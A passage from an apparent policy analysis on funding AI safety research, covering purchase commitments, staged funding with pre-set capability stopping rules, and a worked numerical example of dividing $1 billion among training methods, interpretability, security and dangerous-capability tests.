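In a purchase commitment, the government promises to buy a product at a set price if someone builds one to its specification. Kraprayoon suggests this for secure computing centers where companies can train large models. Taxpayers pay nothing if everyone fails. However, the government has to know exactly what it wants, and its early purchases can help create a much larger market, as those by NASA and the Air Force did for chips. Howell and colleagues cite theoretical work arguing that follow-on contracts motivate inventors better than cash prizes when the government has imperfect information.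 The promise of bigger contracts probably helped the Air Force's Open winners.

A funder should therefore make purchase commitments only for products that lower risk when more people use them. Protection against model theft is a good candidate. A contract to buy a million hours of a "safer" general-purpose agent would mostly subsidize that agent's developer.

### Funding in stages

A funder learns more about a project's spillover once the work has begun, so it can pay a little first and review the project before paying more. Suppose a $100 million program has 50 projects costing $2 million each, and ten of them turn out to advance AI capabilities a lot. If the funder gives each project $300,000 to start and stops funding eight of those ten after a review, it spends $6.4 million on the ten instead of $20 million.

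Nobody seems to have tested capability checks of this kind in a public program. The Air Force program does have two stages, a small award to explore an idea and a larger one, averaging about $830,000, to build a prototype. Howell and colleagues found no effect from winning the larger award, so most of the measurable benefit came from the smaller one. But companies may have worked hard in the first stage because they hoped to reach the second, and a funder that rarely paid for later stages would remove that incentive.

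The funder should write the stopping rule before it sees any results. For example, it might pause a project that raises any general capability score by more than 3 points, unless outside experts think there is at least an 80% chance that a company would have made the same gain within a year. Without such a rule, the funder will be tempted to continue, because a project that makes models more capable often looks like a success. A separate team should run the capability tests so that the researchers can't hide a gain.

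Checks also stop good projects. If each check has a 5% chance of wrongly stopping a harmless project, three checks will stop about 14% of them:

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14

Pausing and then running a second, larger test would avoid most of these mistakes, but students and staff would go unpaid during the pause unless the funder covered their stipends and salaries.

A more basic problem with a stopping rule is that researchers can take what they have already found to a company once their funding ends. The rule can still prevent the later work that makes an idea useful. Much of the capability gain from training with human feedback, for example, came from later work on language models. But OpenAI would have paid for that work anyway, so a stopping rule is most useful for ideas that companies have not yet noticed.

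Sometimes the funder should delay the start instead. The Institute for Progress gives the example of proving mathematically that all the software in critical infrastructure is secure. It thought this would be extremely expensive with the AI models of the time but could suddenly become affordable as models got better at programming. It recommends measuring their progress and preparing to act quickly when they are good enough. A funder who waits uses capability that companies have already built, without adding to it. Waiting makes less sense for research that would take years even with better tools.

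### Dividing $1 billion

Suppose a government has $1 billion to divide among four types of project. It decides that a unit of capability does twice as much harm as a unit of safety does good, and that each unit of capability leads private research to add another half unit. In the break-even rule, a is then 1, b is 2 and m is 0.5, and the net gain from each dollar is:

net gain = s − 3 × c × (1 − d)

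The values in this table are invented, though they roughly follow the earlier judgments about each area:

| Type of project | Safety per dollar (s) | Capability per dollar (c) | Share of capability that would have come anyway (d) | Net gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.20 |
| Interpretability | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| Security | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.77 |
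| Dangerous-capability tests | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.58 |

Suppose each type of research has only enough good projects to use $400 million. The government would then give $400 million each to training methods and interpretability, and the remaining $200 million to security. Training methods come first, despite having by far the most capability spillover, because companies would soon have made 90% of those capability advances anyway.

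That ranking depends heavily on the 90%. Keeping everything else the same, a lower counterfactual share soon moves training methods down the list:

| Share of capability from training methods that would have come anyway | Net gain per dollar | Rank among the four |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.20 | First |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | Tied for first with interpretability |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | Third |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | Last |
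| 0.4 | −0.30 | Last, and harmful |

Security's net gain depends little on the share of its capability advances that would have happened anyway. If that share were zero, the net gain would fall only from 0.77 to 0.65.

A cautious government could leave out training methods and give $400 million each to interpretability and security and $200 million to tests. This plan has a total net gain of 784 million units whatever the share for training methods is. The original plan gains 994 million if the share is 0.9, but only 394 million if it is 0.4. So the original plan could do better by 210 million or worse by 390 million. If those are the only two possibilities, the government should fund training methods only if it is more than 65% sure that the higher share is right:

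390 / (210 + 390) = 0.65

The break-even rule counts safety gains in full, which is too kind to training methods, since much of that safety would also have come anyway. Applying the same discount to both gives:

net gain = (1 − d) × (s − 3 × c)

Interpretability now comes first at 0.30, followed by security at 0.13 and tests at 0.02. Training methods score −0.15 because one dollar buys 1.5 units of safety and 3 units of harm. A higher counterfactual share moves that score closer to zero, but the score stays negative at any share below 100%.

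Training methods can still pass if companies would not have produced some of the safety gain themselves. Assuming 90% of the capability gain would have happened anyway, the program breaks even if a fifth of its safety gain would not have happened without it. A project that adapts a company's existing training method to catch a failure the company has no reason to fix could easily meet that standard, while one that makes models follow instructions a little better probably would not.
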